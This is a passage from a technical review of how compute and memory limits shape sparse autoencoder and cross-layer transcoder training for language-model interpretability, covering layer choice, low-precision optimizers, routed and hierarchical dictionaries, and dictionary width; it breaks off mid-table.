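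For the Qwen-Scope dictionaries, Delisle and Tan found that the FVU outside the dominant direction was 92 to 220 times the total FVU on unfiltered activations, but only about 1.03 times the total once they removed the most extreme 0.8%. Their passages had at most 128 tokens, so 0.8% is about one token per passage, as we would expect if most extreme activations occur at the first position. Passage length therefore affects these scores too, since first tokens make up a larger share of a 64-token passage than of a longer one.

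The large activations also affect which latents look important. Delisle and Tan ranked latents by how much the model's predictions worsened when each one was switched off. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no counterpart in an SAE trained from a different random start. Many of these latents jointly reconstructed the dominant direction, which an SAE can do in many different ways.

Dropping the first token solves the problem only for some models. It reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but left it at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. It also leaves the SAE untrained on the first token's activations, which the model needs because later tokens attend to them. Delisle and Tan instead subtracted the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, the share of top-50 latents with a counterpart rose from 4–39.5%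 to 73–99.5%.

Their SAEs trained on 5 million unique activations, repeated about 16 times. That is too few unique activations for the wider dictionaries, according to Koriagin and colleagues' results, so some of the reported errors may be larger than necessary. But more memory would not have removed the problem. In GPT-2, doubling the dictionary size did not change the typical number of latents devoted to the dominant direction.

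## Layer choice and dictionaries that span several layers

A developer with a fixed budget can train one dictionary on a single layer, separate dictionaries for every layer, or one joint model of all layers. For Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers and activations of length 4,096, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 32,768 latents per layer has about 94 billion parameters. The table shows what else could be trained with the same number of parameters. With dense multiplication, models with equal parameter counts also need roughly equal computation per token.

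| Use of 94 billion parameters | Layers covered | Latents per layer |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary | 1 | 11.5 million |
| Separate dictionaries | 36 | 319,000 |
| One CLT | 36 | 32,768 |

The single dictionary has the best chance of finding rare concepts, but it can't show where in the model they arise. Separate dictionaries cover every layer, though nothing links their latents. The CLT links them but has a tenth as many latents per layer, because the number of decoders grows with the square of the number of layers.

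### Is a middle or late layer best?

Developers who study a single layer usually pick one between halfway and five sixths of the way through the model. Gao and colleagues compared the layers of GPT-2 small, using 32,768 latents with 32 active per token, and found that the best layer depended on the measure.

| Measure | Where SAEs did best |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | Early layers; the error grows with depth and falls again at the end |
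| Damage to the model's predictions | Early layers; the damage grows with depth |
| Fit of short token patterns | Early layers |
| Probes for known concepts | Later layers |
| Narrowness of ablation effects | Later layers |

Early layers score better on three measures, probably because their activations are still close to the individual tokens. That also makes them less useful for finding abstract concepts. The group chose layer 8 of 12 after initial results from the last layer looked worse. Those results are a reason to avoid the last layer, but not to prefer layer 8 over layer 6 or 10.

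He, Wang and colleagues measured how well Qwen3-1.7B still predicted text from SAE reconstructions. For the residual stream and the MLP outputs, SAEs preserved most of the performance in the first two layers, much less in layers 2 to 4, and then gradually more from layer 5 to layer 27, the last. In GPT-2 small, by contrast, the loss in performance grew with depth. The two studies used different kinds of SAE and different L0 values, which may explain part of the difference, but a developer can't assume that the best layer in one model will be at the same depth in another.

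The choice of site within a layer raises the same problem. In Qwen3-4B, SAEs on attention outputs explained a large share of the variance but preserved the model's predictions worst. SAEs on MLP outputs preserved predictions better, even though they explained noticeably less variance in the middle layers. Ranking the two sites by explained variance would therefore give the opposite order from ranking them by how well the SAEs preserve predictions.

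Wider dictionaries also did worse on attention outputs. At the same L0, dictionaries with 65,000 latents preserved predictions less consistently across layers than those with 16,000, and at layer 2 the wide ones explained unusually little variance. He, Wang and colleagues suspect feature splitting and absorption. Poor training may also be a cause, since they used the same learning rate and the same 5 billion tokens for both widths. By Gao and colleagues' rules, a dictionary four times as wide needs a maximum learning rate half as high and more than twice as many tokens. But wide dictionaries at the other two sites used the same settings and didn't have this problem, so poor training can't be the whole explanation.

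For their refusal experiment, the group chose the layer by results on the task instead of using these curves. At every layer, they subtracted the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They then picked the resulting direction whose removal most reduced the model's refusals of harmful requests. They excluded directions from the last fifth of the model and any that changed its answers to harmless requests too much. In each model, the chosen direction came from a layer somewhat past the middle.

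That search doesn't require an SAE, so a developer can run it first and then train a dictionary only where one is needed. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the model into another to see which layers affect the answer. Based on the results, it trained one SAE with 16,000 latents at layer 9 of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. A layer found this way may suit only one task and model, and the later unlearning study with fictional authors found no consistently best layer.

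### A different layer for each token

Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeSAE*, let the layer vary from token to token. For each layer $l$ they compute a score,

$$s_l = \nabla_{h_l} \log p(\text{target}) \cdot h_l ,$$

where $h_l$ is the activation at that layer and the target is the next token. The score estimates how much the log-probability of the target would fall if the activation were zero. Suppose the activation is (3, −2) at layer 5 with gradient (0.2, −0.1), and (4, 1) at layer 9 with gradient (0.1, 0.1). The scores are 0.8 and 0.5, so the SAE trains on the activation from layer 5.

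The group also rescales the scores so that layers with large gradients don't dominate. But for each token, it subtracts the same mean from every layer's score and divides by the same spread, so the highest-scoring layer stays the same. Any bias toward layers with large gradients therefore remains.

The experiments used layers 3 to 11 of the 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, with 16,384 latents and 100 million tokens. Layer 11, the conventional choice at about three quarters of the depth, had the highest score for only 17.8% of tokens, though this was the largest share of any layer. Layer 3 had 15.4%, and the others had 8% to 10% each. If the scores are even roughly right, an SAE at the usual layer misses the most relevant activation for most tokens.

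ScopeSAE produced 5,319 interpretable latents, compared with 2,916 for a TopK SAE of the same width at layer 11. GPT-4o also rated ScopeSAE's latents higher (4.44 out of 5, versus 4.15). These results are better evidence for covering several layers than for the selection rule, because nine layers probably contain more distinct concepts than one, whatever rule selects among them. Of 100 latents that Zeng and colleagues examined, 87 fired only on activations from a single layer, so the dictionary resembles several narrow dictionaries side by side.

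An earlier method, RouteSAE, trains a small network to choose the layer. In this comparison, the network sent 99.4% of tokens to layer 3. Its training minimizes reconstruction error, so it favors the layers that are easiest to reconstruct, which in GPT-2 small were the early ones. A developer who compared layers by reconstruction error alone might also choose an early layer.

Replacing the model's activations with ScopeSAE's reconstructions lowered its loss on text by 0.20. The loss also fell when the target was the model's most likely next token instead of the true one. But ScopeSAE changed the model's predictions much more than the TopK SAE did, with a divergence of 495 versus 109. Zeng and colleagues argue that ScopeSAE discards components irrelevant to the prediction. The larger divergence is still a drawback for someone who wants to explain what the model does, including its mistakes.

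By the earlier operation counts, ScopeSAE needs around 5 billion operations per token on this model, about the same as nine separate SAEs of the same width sharing one forward pass. It saves little computation because scoring the layers requires a backward pass through the language model, which takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass. ScopeSAE mainly reduces storage and the number of latents people have to interpret.

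### Sharing one dictionary between neighboring layers

Adjacent layers have similar activations because each adds only a little to the residual stream. *Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) uses this similarity to train fewer SAEs. The method measures the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers, merges the most similar layers into groups, and trains one SAE per group on activations from randomly chosen layers within it. Using fewer groups saves more computation, but less similar layers then have to share an SAE. The researchers chose the smallest number of groups for which the largest angle in each group, averaged across groups, stayed below a threshold. Reconstruction deteriorated faster above that threshold.

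They tested the method on three Pythia models, with 128 active latents and an expansion factor of 16. They trained each SAE on a billion tokens, whether it covered one layer or several. The table also includes a narrower SAE for every layer, which a developer with the same budget might choose instead.

| Model | Layers | Groups | Computation saved | FVU, shared | FVU, narrower | Rise in loss, shared | Rise in loss, narrower |
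|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 6 | 42.5% | 0.108 | 0.115 | 6.0% | 7.4% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 9 | 53.3% | 0.138 | 0.146 | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 6 | 53.7% | 0.182 | 0.188 | 6.4% | 8.1% |

Sharing SAEs across layers increased the FVU by about 0.015 and made the rise in loss about 0.6 percentage points larger, compared with using a full-width SAE at every layer. Part of this difference may come from data, since an SAE shared by three layers is trained on only a third as many activations from each. Explanation scores hardly changed, though the researchers scored only 64 latents per SAE.

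For the same compute, sharing a dictionary across a group of layers worked better in all three models than training a smaller one for each layer. For Pythia-1B, the comparison was between six shared dictionaries with 32,768 latents each and 16 single-layer dictionaries with 12,288 each. Developers with limited compute who train a narrow dictionary at every layer, as in many releases, may be giving up quality unnecessarily. The study doesn't test absorption or concept removal, though, where narrower dictionaries often do better.

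The same study is an unusually clear example of hardware setting the batch size. Ghilardi and colleagues used batches of 131,072 for the smallest model, 65,536 for the next and 32,768 for the largest, "to maximize computational usage". The table of pre-activations takes 6, 4 and 4 GiB respectively, as we would expect if memory were the limit.

Dictionaries can also carry over from one version of a model to another. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* reports that a Gemma Scope SAE trained on the base version of Gemma 2 2B increased that model's loss by 0.863 and the chat-tuned version's loss by 0.886. The transfer added little to the loss, although both increases are large.

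### A joint model that divides its own budget

Methods that link the layers differ in how much they train at once. A CLT trains the dictionaries for all layers together. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) proposes training one layer's dictionary at a time, starting from the output, so that each layer's latents predict those of the next. Each dictionary then has to match only its neighbor, but the dictionaries can't be trained in parallel.

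In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs of the size in the first table, with 32,768 latents at each of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers. They aimed for an average of 360 active latents per token across the whole model, which is simplest to enforce by allowing exactly ten per layer. With this equal split, the unexplained variance was 5% to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19 and under 4% in the last. He, Wang and colleagues also found the MLP outputs of Qwen3-4B's middle layers hard to reconstruct.

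Cross-Layer TopK instead pools the latents of all layers and keeps the 360 with the highest scores for each token. A latent's score is its firing strength times the combined length of its output directions, so a latent that writes strongly to many layers ranks higher. The CLT can then use more latents in the layers where they reduce the error most.

Latents shifted toward the middle layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 latents per token, with a peak of 14.4 at layer 16, while the last layer received 0.9. In layers 15 to 19, the unexplained variance fell by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points but remained high. Overall, 27 layers improved and the last nine got worse, by up to 2.2 points.

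Zhuo and colleagues compared four designs, including one that also shares the budget across the tokens in a batch, as BatchTopK does.

| Design | Active latents | FVU | Dead latents | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten per layer | 360 | 27.6% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Shared across layers and batch | 289 | 29.0% | — | 0.578 | 0.889 |
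| Shared across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The last two columns give scores for attribution graphs, which are circuit graphs built from active latents. Whatever the CLT fails to reconstruct enters the graph as uninterpretable error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the prediction that runs from the prompt through latents alone. Replacement scores are much lower than completeness scores because errors compound along a path. If a prediction gets 80% of its input from one latent, that latent gets 90% of its input from the prompt, and error nodes supply the rest in both cases, the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

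Sharing the budget across layers reduced the average FVU by only 0.6 points. According to the group's scaling fits, doubling the number of latents reduces FVU by about 11%, or 3 points, but it also doubles the parameters, whereas sharing the budget takes almost no extra resources. The gain in the replacement score, from 0.577 to 0.617, looks larger, though it was measured on 100 prompts.

The design that also shares across the batch did slightly better during training, with an FVU of 27.0%, but lost its advantage when fixed thresholds replaced the batch selection. The researchers estimated each latent's threshold from batches in which it fired. This made the thresholds too high for latents that fire in bursts, so only 289 latents per token remained active.

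JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction despite having more active latents. It never reached its target of 360 active latents, because the sparsity penalty fades as the count approaches the target. Increasing the penalty too quickly caused many latents to die, and finding a good schedule took repeated training runs. A better-tuned run might close some of the gap, but each attempt means training another CLT with 94 billion parameters.

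A fixed count also makes training faster. With 360 active latents per token, the GPUs can exchange only those latents instead of combining partial reconstructions of 36 × 4,096 numbers. On 128 GPUs, this change, along with dividing the weights to match, cut the time for 8,192 tokens from 1.025 to 0.552 seconds. Skipping the zeros in the decoder reduced it to 0.355 seconds, 2.9 times as fast as the baseline. At these speeds, the study's 3.2 billion training tokens would take 39 hours instead of 111. The baseline was the same model with a less efficient layout, so these figures don't compare a fixed count with JumpReLU, which can also use sparse decoding once its L0 is low enough.

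### CLT size and the circuits it reveals

Zhuo and colleagues write that the computation required kept them from training larger CLTs. Unlike them, the developers of the large SAE releases don't say directly that hardware limited dictionary size.

Anthropic has trained much larger CLTs. Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million latents in total on an 18-layer model, and with up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The Qwen3-8B CLT has 1.2 million. The largest CLT for the 18-layer model has about 556,000 latents per layer, 17 times as many as the one for Qwen3-8B. A Qwen3-8B CLT with that many latents per layer would have 1.6 trillion parameters. If Zhuo and colleagues' trend continued that far, its FVU would be about 17%, down from 27%. This is a long extrapolation, since the fit covers only 8,192 to 32,768 latents per layer.

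Even a large CLT is an incomplete substitute for the model. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the 18-layer model's MLP blocks with their largest CLT for that model, the result chose the same next token as the original on only half of the prompts.

Size mainly affects how much of a computation the graph can show. In the best Qwen3-8B graphs, about 38% of the influence on the prediction still starts at error nodes. Some of that influence may come from concepts that a larger CLT would have latents for, so a step missing from a graph is weak evidence that the model doesn't perform it. Ameisen and colleagues found a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as their CLTs grew. But with JumpReLU, L0 changed along with size, so their results don't isolate the effect of more latents. These aggregate scores also don't show whether a particular published circuit would change in a larger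 CLT.

More latents might not correct another distortion. Suppose a model computes one concept at layer 3 and uses it to compute a second at layer 10. A faithful CLT needs two active latents, but a single latent at layer 3 can write both results, and the graph then shows no computation at layer 10. The sparsity limit favors this shortcut at any dictionary size because it frees an active latent for something else. In the Qwen3-8B CLT, layer 3 received 13.8 latents per token although it was easy to reconstruct, which Zhuo and colleagues attribute to early latents being able to write to every later layer with little penalty.

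### What decides the layer

Hardware explains little about which layer a developer picks for a single SAE, because training takes about the same resources at any depth. The research question can determine the layer, as it did for refusal and for unlearning, through tests that take far less computation than training dictionaries at every layer. When no specific task guides the choice, developers often follow convention. Zeng and colleagues put their single-layer baselines at three quarters of the depth because that is standard practice. They cite Gao and colleagues, who chose layer 8 after a comparison in a much smaller model.

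Tracing a circuit requires covering every layer, which developers make feasible by using narrower dictionaries, sharing dictionaries across layers or studying a smaller model. Group-SAE suggests that sharing harms reconstruction the least, but a shared latent can't by itself show at which layer a concept first appears, which circuit researchers often need to know.

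## Experiments that lower the hardware cost

If hardware limits have shaped both hyperparameters and findings, methods that let developers train SAEs with less hardware should lead them to choose different hyperparameters and find things they missed before.

### A million latents on one GPU

In Goodfire's low-precision study, chanind-goodfire tried to save GPU memory by storing numbers in fewer than 32 bits, which rounds each number to one of fewer possible values. The study compared eleven recipes with different precision for the weights, the matrix multiplications and the optimizer state (the running averages that Adam keeps for every weight). In the main comparison, each SAE had 32,768 latents and trained on activations from one layer of Gemma 2 2B or Qwen2.5-3B for 500 million tokens.

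Storing the weights in 16 bits and the optimizer state in 8 bits reduced peak memory from 49.57 to 22.46 GiB for a dictionary of 262,144 latents. Each step also ran 1.41 times as fast.

Recomputation saves memory by discarding the largest intermediate results and calculating them again when they are needed, for 65,536 latents at a time. Training uses these results twice, first to compute the reconstruction and later to compute the gradients, and the program normally keeps them in memory in between. Recomputation does not change the training objective. For 524,288 latents with 8-bit optimizer state, it cut memory use from 44.63 to 22.93 GiB and made each step 39% longer.

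With recomputation and low precision together, 1,048,576 latents fit on one H100 alongside the language model, using 56.5 GiB. Recomputation alone allowed 524,288 latents at full precision, so adding low precision only doubled the width.

At first, a software bug made low precision seem to save no memory, and all eleven recipes ran out at the same width. The program kept a few small quantities, such as a bias, in 32 bits, and combining them with the widest table of numbers converted the whole table to 32 bits. Fixing this halved peak memory at the old maximum width. The researchers could easily have mistaken the bug for a hardware limit.

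The million-latent run lasted 200 steps, so the SAE trained on fewer tokens than it had latents, and the run provides no evidence about the latents' quality. At the measured speed, training on 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours. Training on 16 billion, as Google DeepMind did for its million-latent dictionaries, would take about 35 days. A small group can now fit a dictionary this wide in memory, but training it might still take too long.

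### Where low precision does damage

Storing the weights in 16 bits or multiplying matrices in 8 bits made almost no difference to quality. The optimizer state caused the loss in quality, which appeared mainly on unusually large activations. The study left the first token of each sequence out of training, whose activation is about 14 times as long as an ordinary one in Gemma and 55 times in Qwen. The table shows how well the Gemma SAEs reconstructed these activations. All the recipes below the first row use 16-bit weights.

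| Optimizer state | Peak memory at 1,048,576 latents | Error on first tokens, relative to full precision |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, with 32-bit weights | Does not fit | 1 |
| 16-bit | 54.38 GiB | 1.2 |
| 8-bit integers, stochastic rounding | 45.54 GiB | 2.1 |
| 8-bit integers | 45.54 GiB | 23.5 |
| 4-bit integers | 77.25 GiB | 24.4 |
| 8-bit floating point | 45.51 GiB | 65.7 |

The 4-bit recipe needs the most memory because the software expands both running averages to 32 bits during each update. The 16-bit recipe takes 9 GiB more than the 8-bit ones, but a million latents would still fit beside the language model on an 80 GB GPU. That GPU therefore doesn't require 8-bit state at this width, although the error of 1.2 comes from a single run.

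Topollai and Choromanska (2026) explain in *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* how rounding can freeze a running average. At each step, Adam typically moves its average of a weight's squared gradients a thousandth of the way toward the newest value. Suppose the average is 1 and the next larger value the format can store is 1.125. A squared gradient of 4 should raise the average to 1.003, but the program rounds this back to 1. They estimate that rounding cancels about 95% of updates to a 16-bit average and nearly all updates to an 8-bit floating-point one.

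Stochastic rounding rounds up or down at random, with probabilities that make the result correct on average. In the example, it would store 1.125 about 2.4% of the time and 1 otherwise. Most steps still leave the stored value unchanged, but over many steps the average can follow the gradients. In the SAE study, stochastic rounding reduced the error on Gemma's first tokens from 23.5 to 2.1 times the full-precision error and lengthened each step by only 1.6%. In a small language model, Topollai and Choromanska recovered the remaining loss by also resetting the averages to zero at regular intervals, which none of the eleven SAE recipes did.

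The success of stochastic rounding suggests that frozen averages cause the errors on first tokens, but chanind-goodfire doesn't show why large activations are affected most. Unfamiliarity alone can't explain it, because on another kind of token left out of training, with activations smaller than usual, the error of every recipe stayed between 0.94 and 1.24 times that of full precision. The damage doesn't simply grow with activation size either, because Qwen's first tokens have larger activations than Gemma's but the error on them rose only 5.6-fold.

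The problem hardly showed up in standard tests. Over 113 sparse probing tasks, 8-bit state without stochastic rounding lowered the average score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both changes are smaller than the differences between full-precision runs with different random starts. RAVEL showed no clear loss either. Matryoshka SAEs vary less from run to run, so the researchers could detect a drop of 0.0061 in their probing score, but their error on first tokens was 43 times that of full precision.

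The error matters little to developers who never apply their SAEs to first tokens. Including those tokens in training might also prevent the error, but the study didn't test this.

Low precision had a more general effect on SAEs with learned thresholds. With the same data and sparsity penalty, L0 was 17 at full precision, 70 with 8-bit optimizer state, and 86 when stochastic rounding was added. These SAEs start with low thresholds, and training raises them so that fewer latents fire. With 8-bit state, each step moved the thresholds about one-thirteenth as far as at full precision, so more latents kept firing.

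Keeping the optimizer state for the thresholds in 32 bits mostly removed the effect of 8-bit state on L0. In shorter runs, L0 was 20 at full precision, 331 with 8-bit state throughout, and 27 with the fix. The fix takes about 8 MiB of memory for a million latents. The evidence for it comes from one random start. Without the fix, a developer who lowers precision to save memory also changes L0 unintentionally. In the longer runs, this change brought L0 closer to the target of 100. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, an L0 of 17 is probably low enough to make latents mix features.

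### Does extra width improve the scores?

The study also trained SAEs at three widths and four token budgets on Gemma 2 2B, all with 16-bit weights and 8-bit optimizer state. The table gives their probing scores.

| Latents | 114M tokens | 227M tokens | 455M tokens | 909M tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 | 0.7853 | 0.7859 | 0.7835 | 0.7847 |
| 131,072 | 0.7895 | 0.7835 | 0.7918 | 0.7783 |
| 524,288 | 0.7775 | 0.7800 | 0.7747 | 0.7812 |

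The scores span 0.017, less than the smallest difference the researchers could reliably detect, 0.028. A probe on the original activations scores 0.926, so the SAEs had plenty of room to improve. A shortage of data for the wider dictionaries probably doesn't explain the flat scores. By Gao and colleagues' rule, a dictionary 16 times as wide needs five to six times as many tokens, but even with eight times the data, the widest dictionary scored no better than the narrowest (0.7812 versus 0.7853).

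Errors on first tokens varied far more. They ranged from 8 to about 5,500 times the same SAE's error on ordinary tokens, and tended to rise with both width and training data. At full precision, the ratio still rose from 2.8 to 17 as the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 131,072 latents, so low precision was not the only cause. A wider dictionary can therefore generalize worse to inputs outside its training data while its probing score stays the same.

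A different kind of SAE, BeFOND, did benefit measurably from width on the same layer and the same number of probing tasks. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), which proposed BeFOND, compared dictionaries of 16,384 to 524,288 latents, trained on 50 million tokens. Over this range, BeFOND's probing accuracy with a single latent rose from 77.1% to 78.9%, compared with a rise of about 0.6 percentage points for BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. BeFOND's RAVEL score rose from 0.786 to 0.827.

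An ordinary encoder uses the activation to calculate each latent's initial value independently of the others, so one feature can trigger several latents with similar directions. BeFOND revises all the latents' values together over ten steps, and a latent that already accounts for part of the activation reduces the values of similar ones. Its training also compensates for the small updates that rare latents usually receive.

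These results suggest that wide dictionaries can provide better latents for known concepts, but that ordinary training gains little from the extra width. BeFOND's repeated steps require more computation per token. Limited computation may therefore affect quality by favoring simple encoders, even when memory allows a very wide dictionary.

### Sending each activation to a small SAE

Switch SAEs reduce computation instead. Mudide and colleagues divide a dictionary of $M$ latents among $N$ smaller SAEs, called experts. A small network, the router, gives each expert a probability and sends the activation only to the most probable one. If that is expert $i$, the reconstruction is

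$$\hat{x} = p_i(x)\,E_i(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{pre}},$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the expert's probability and $E_i$ its TopK reconstruction. Multiplying by the probability lets training adjust the router. An extra loss term encourages the router to use all experts equally.

With dense multiplication, a training step for an ordinary SAE with $M$ latents and input dimension $d$ takes about $12Md$ operations per token. A Switch SAE that divides the same latents among $N$ experts takes about $6(dN + 2Md/N)$. For GPT-2 small, with 24,576 latents and 16 experts, this is 226 million operations for the ordinary SAE and 14 million for the Switch SAE. With sparse kernels, routing mainly reduces the computation in the encoder pass.

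Routing also makes the table of pre-activations $N$ times smaller, but a million latents on Gemma 2 2B would still need 72 GiB for weights, gradients and running averages. Low precision mainly saves memory, so it complements routing.

Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as TopK SAEs with a tenth of the computation. When a Switch SAE had up to eight experts, each with as many latents as the TopK SAE, it used about the same computation and reconstructed better at every sparsity level tested. When the two types had the same total number of latents, Switch SAEs did slightly worse.

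The likely reason is that experts duplicate each other's latents. If one expert handles French text and another handles recipes, a French recipe can go to only one of them. If it goes to the French expert, that expert needs its own latent for recipes, or the reconstruction loses that feature. In Switch SAEs, 5% to 10% of latents had a near-duplicate, compared with almost none in TopK SAEs.

Routing worked much better on the residual stream than elsewhere. At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with equal widths, routing lowered explained variance from 0.989 to 0.987 on the residual stream, from 0.846 to 0.803 on attention outputs, and from 0.782 to 0.733 on MLP outputs. Someone tracing circuits through every part of a layer would therefore lose more explained variance than someone studying only the residual stream.

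Mudide and colleagues also had a language model use descriptions of latents to predict where they fire. At equal computation, Switch latents scored about as well as TopK latents. At equal width, the language model correctly identified more of the passages where latents fire for Switch than for TopK, but it also had more false positives, perhaps because frequent latents had duplicates. They did not test steering or circuit discovery, which duplicates might complicate.

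The later paper *Beyond Redundancy* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) found that a Switch SAE on GPT-2 reconstructed no better than a TopK SAE at equal computation, despite having 32 times as many latents. The Switch SAE had 32 experts of 768 latents each, and the TopK SAE had 768 latents in total. The two studies' results may differ because such small experts have little room for duplicates.

Xu and colleagues then activated at least two experts per token and chose the strongest latents from all active experts together. A French expert and a recipe expert can both contribute to the same reconstruction. They also rescaled the encoder weights to make latents within each expert more distinct. At L0 values of 32 to 128, the combined design had 37% to 43% less error than the best alternative using the same amount of computation. It also had far fewer duplicates and better explanation scores. Using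 more than two experts helped little, so choosing a single expert may cause much of the weakness of Switch SAEs.

Another routed design separates general concepts from specific ones. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) attaches a small dictionary to every latent of an ordinary SAE and runs it only when that latent fires. A latent for marriage, for example, has more specific latents for divorce and engagement. If each of 16,384 general latents had 64 specific ones, the whole SAE would contain about a million latents. It would take little more computation than the general latents alone, because each small dictionary works with a short vector instead of the full activation.

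On Gemma 2 2B, the design reconstructed activations better than a standard SAE, and Muchane and colleagues report that its latents were at least as interpretable. The design also rules out one form of absorption, because a specific latent can't fire unless its general latent does. But only one specific latent per general latent can be active at a time, so representing a text about both an engagement and a divorce would require another general latent.

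### One training run for several sparsity levels

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, avoid training a separate SAE for each L0 by using a different loss, HierarchicalTopK. For each token, it measures the error using only the strongest latent, then the strongest two, and so on up to $k$, and averages the results:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert x - \hat{x}_j \rVert_2^2 .$$

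For the French recipe from the first toy example, the error is 4.42 with the French latent alone and 0.02 with both latents, so the average for $k$ = 2 is 2.22. The SAE therefore learns to give useful reconstructions at every L0 up to $k$, so a user can choose L0 after training.

The group trained one such SAE on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents and $k$ = 128. It reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK and BatchTopK SAEs trained separately for L0 values of 32, 64 and 128. A training step used the same amount of memory as the group's own TopK code and took 10.05 milliseconds, compared with 9.92. In the earlier example of 78 sites and five sparsity levels, one run per site would reduce training from 98 days to about 20. *AdaptiveK* also replaces separate runs with one.

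The HierarchicalTopK SAE's explanation score was almost the same at an L0 of 128 as at 32, whereas the scores of ordinary SAEs fell as L0 rose. If this holds more widely, developers would have less reason to limit L0 to keep latents readable. However, HierarchicalTopK did not extrapolate well beyond an L0 of 128, the top of its training range, while BatchTopK SAEs kept improving up to 512.

The loss may also encourage mixed latents, because it includes errors at very low L0. In the earlier example of French text and French recipes, the correct dictionary has an error of 0.4 with one active latent and 0 with two. The mixed dictionary, which has a latent for French recipes instead of recipes, can have zero error with either one or two. The two dictionaries therefore have equal error when L0 is fixed at 2, but the averaged loss is 0.2 lower for the mixed one. Balagansky and colleagues tested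 only language model activations, so their results don't show how often such mixing happens.

### Building latents from shared parts

Kurochkin and colleagues reduce the encoder's work in KronSAE by computing fewer values than there are latents and combining them in pairs. They divide the encoder into $h$ groups, each with $m$ values of one kind, $u_i$, and $n$ of another, $v_j$. Every pair gives one latent:

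$$z_{ij} = \sqrt{u_i v_j}\ \text{ if both are positive, and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

For instance, the encoder could compute six values, three for colors and three for shapes, and combine them into nine latents. If blue has a value of 4 and square has a value of 1, the latent for a blue square fires with strength 2. TopK then selects among the combined latents as usual.

The encoder takes $dh(m+n)$ multiplications instead of $dhmn$, which is half as many when $m = n = 4$. It saves nothing when $m = 1$, the setting that most consistently matched TopK's reconstruction. Kurochkin and colleagues could cut encoder computation by more than 40% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B while losing less than 1% of explained variance. The decoder keeps its full size, so the saving in memory is smaller.

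They tested interpretability more thoroughly than most developers of efficient designs. At 16,384 latents, explanation scores matched or exceeded those of ordinary SAEs when $m$ was at least 2, and absorption tended to be lower. The combined latents were also easier to interpret than the values that form them. One of these values responded to the suffix "-like", to geographical regions and to spiritual matters, and pairing it with different partners separated these meanings.

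Combining values in this way also makes it easy to learn latents for composite concepts, such as "blue square", which may not be features of the model. Absorption and explanation scores don't measure this.

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* saves storage by giving each latent's direction only a few nonzero entries, in positions fixed before training. Its main test, with 4,096 latents and 200,000 training tokens on a model with 70 million parameters, was too small to show whether this restriction would work for a large dictionary.

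### What changes when the limits are removed

Together, these methods relax the limits on memory, computation per token and the number of sparsity levels a group can try. None of them reduces the computation needed to generate activations from a large language model. Storing the activations and reusing them is a better way to do that.

Most of the quality checks used widths that hardware already allowed. KronSAE's interpretation tests used 16,384 latents, and the Goodfire comparison of precision recipes used 32,768. The probing tests that reached 524,288 latents covered only concepts people had chosen in advance. A dictionary could gain thousands of rare concepts without improving these scores, and none of the studies counted such concepts before and after removing a limit.

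Developers haven't moved to much wider dictionaries either. Gemma Scope 2, released after Mudide and colleagues' work, has the same maximum width as the original Gemma Scope, and the two 2026 collections for Qwen models have narrower dictionaries. If computation per token had been the main limit on width, at least some of these releases might have used routing to train wider dictionaries. Developers may have avoided routing because of duplicate latents, extra engineering or the wish to stay comparable with earlier work. It is too early to judge the response to Goodfire's memory savings.

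## How hardware-driven settings could bias published findings

The argument that hardware has biased interpretability research assumes that a developer chose a setting because of its compute requirements, that the setting changed which features the dictionary found, and that the researchers who published the finding did not test it at other settings. Suppose a group has only enough compute for 16,384 latents per layer, finds no latent for a rare chemical element, and concludes that the model doesn't represent that element. If a dictionary of a million latents would have included one, and the group would have used that size with more compute, then the hardware limit caused a false finding.

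The first premise is the hardest to establish, because developers seldom explain their settings. Experiments can test the second, and readers can usually check the third in a paper's methods section. For example, all the SAEs in Wang and colleagues' steering study had about 16,000 latents, so the researchers could test the effect of L0 on their results but not the effect of width.

### Rare concepts

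The best evidence that width changes which concepts a dictionary contains comes from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues gave the model a prompt naming a concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five latents that fired most strongly on the last token. They used Sonnet to describe what each latent fires on, and a person judged whether any description was specifically about the concept. The model can list every London borough, but only about 60% of them had a latent in the largest dictionary.

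The group then examined 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. It counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the training data. A concept was 50% likely to have a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents.

| Dictionary | Live latents | Even chance of a latent if the concept occurs about once in |
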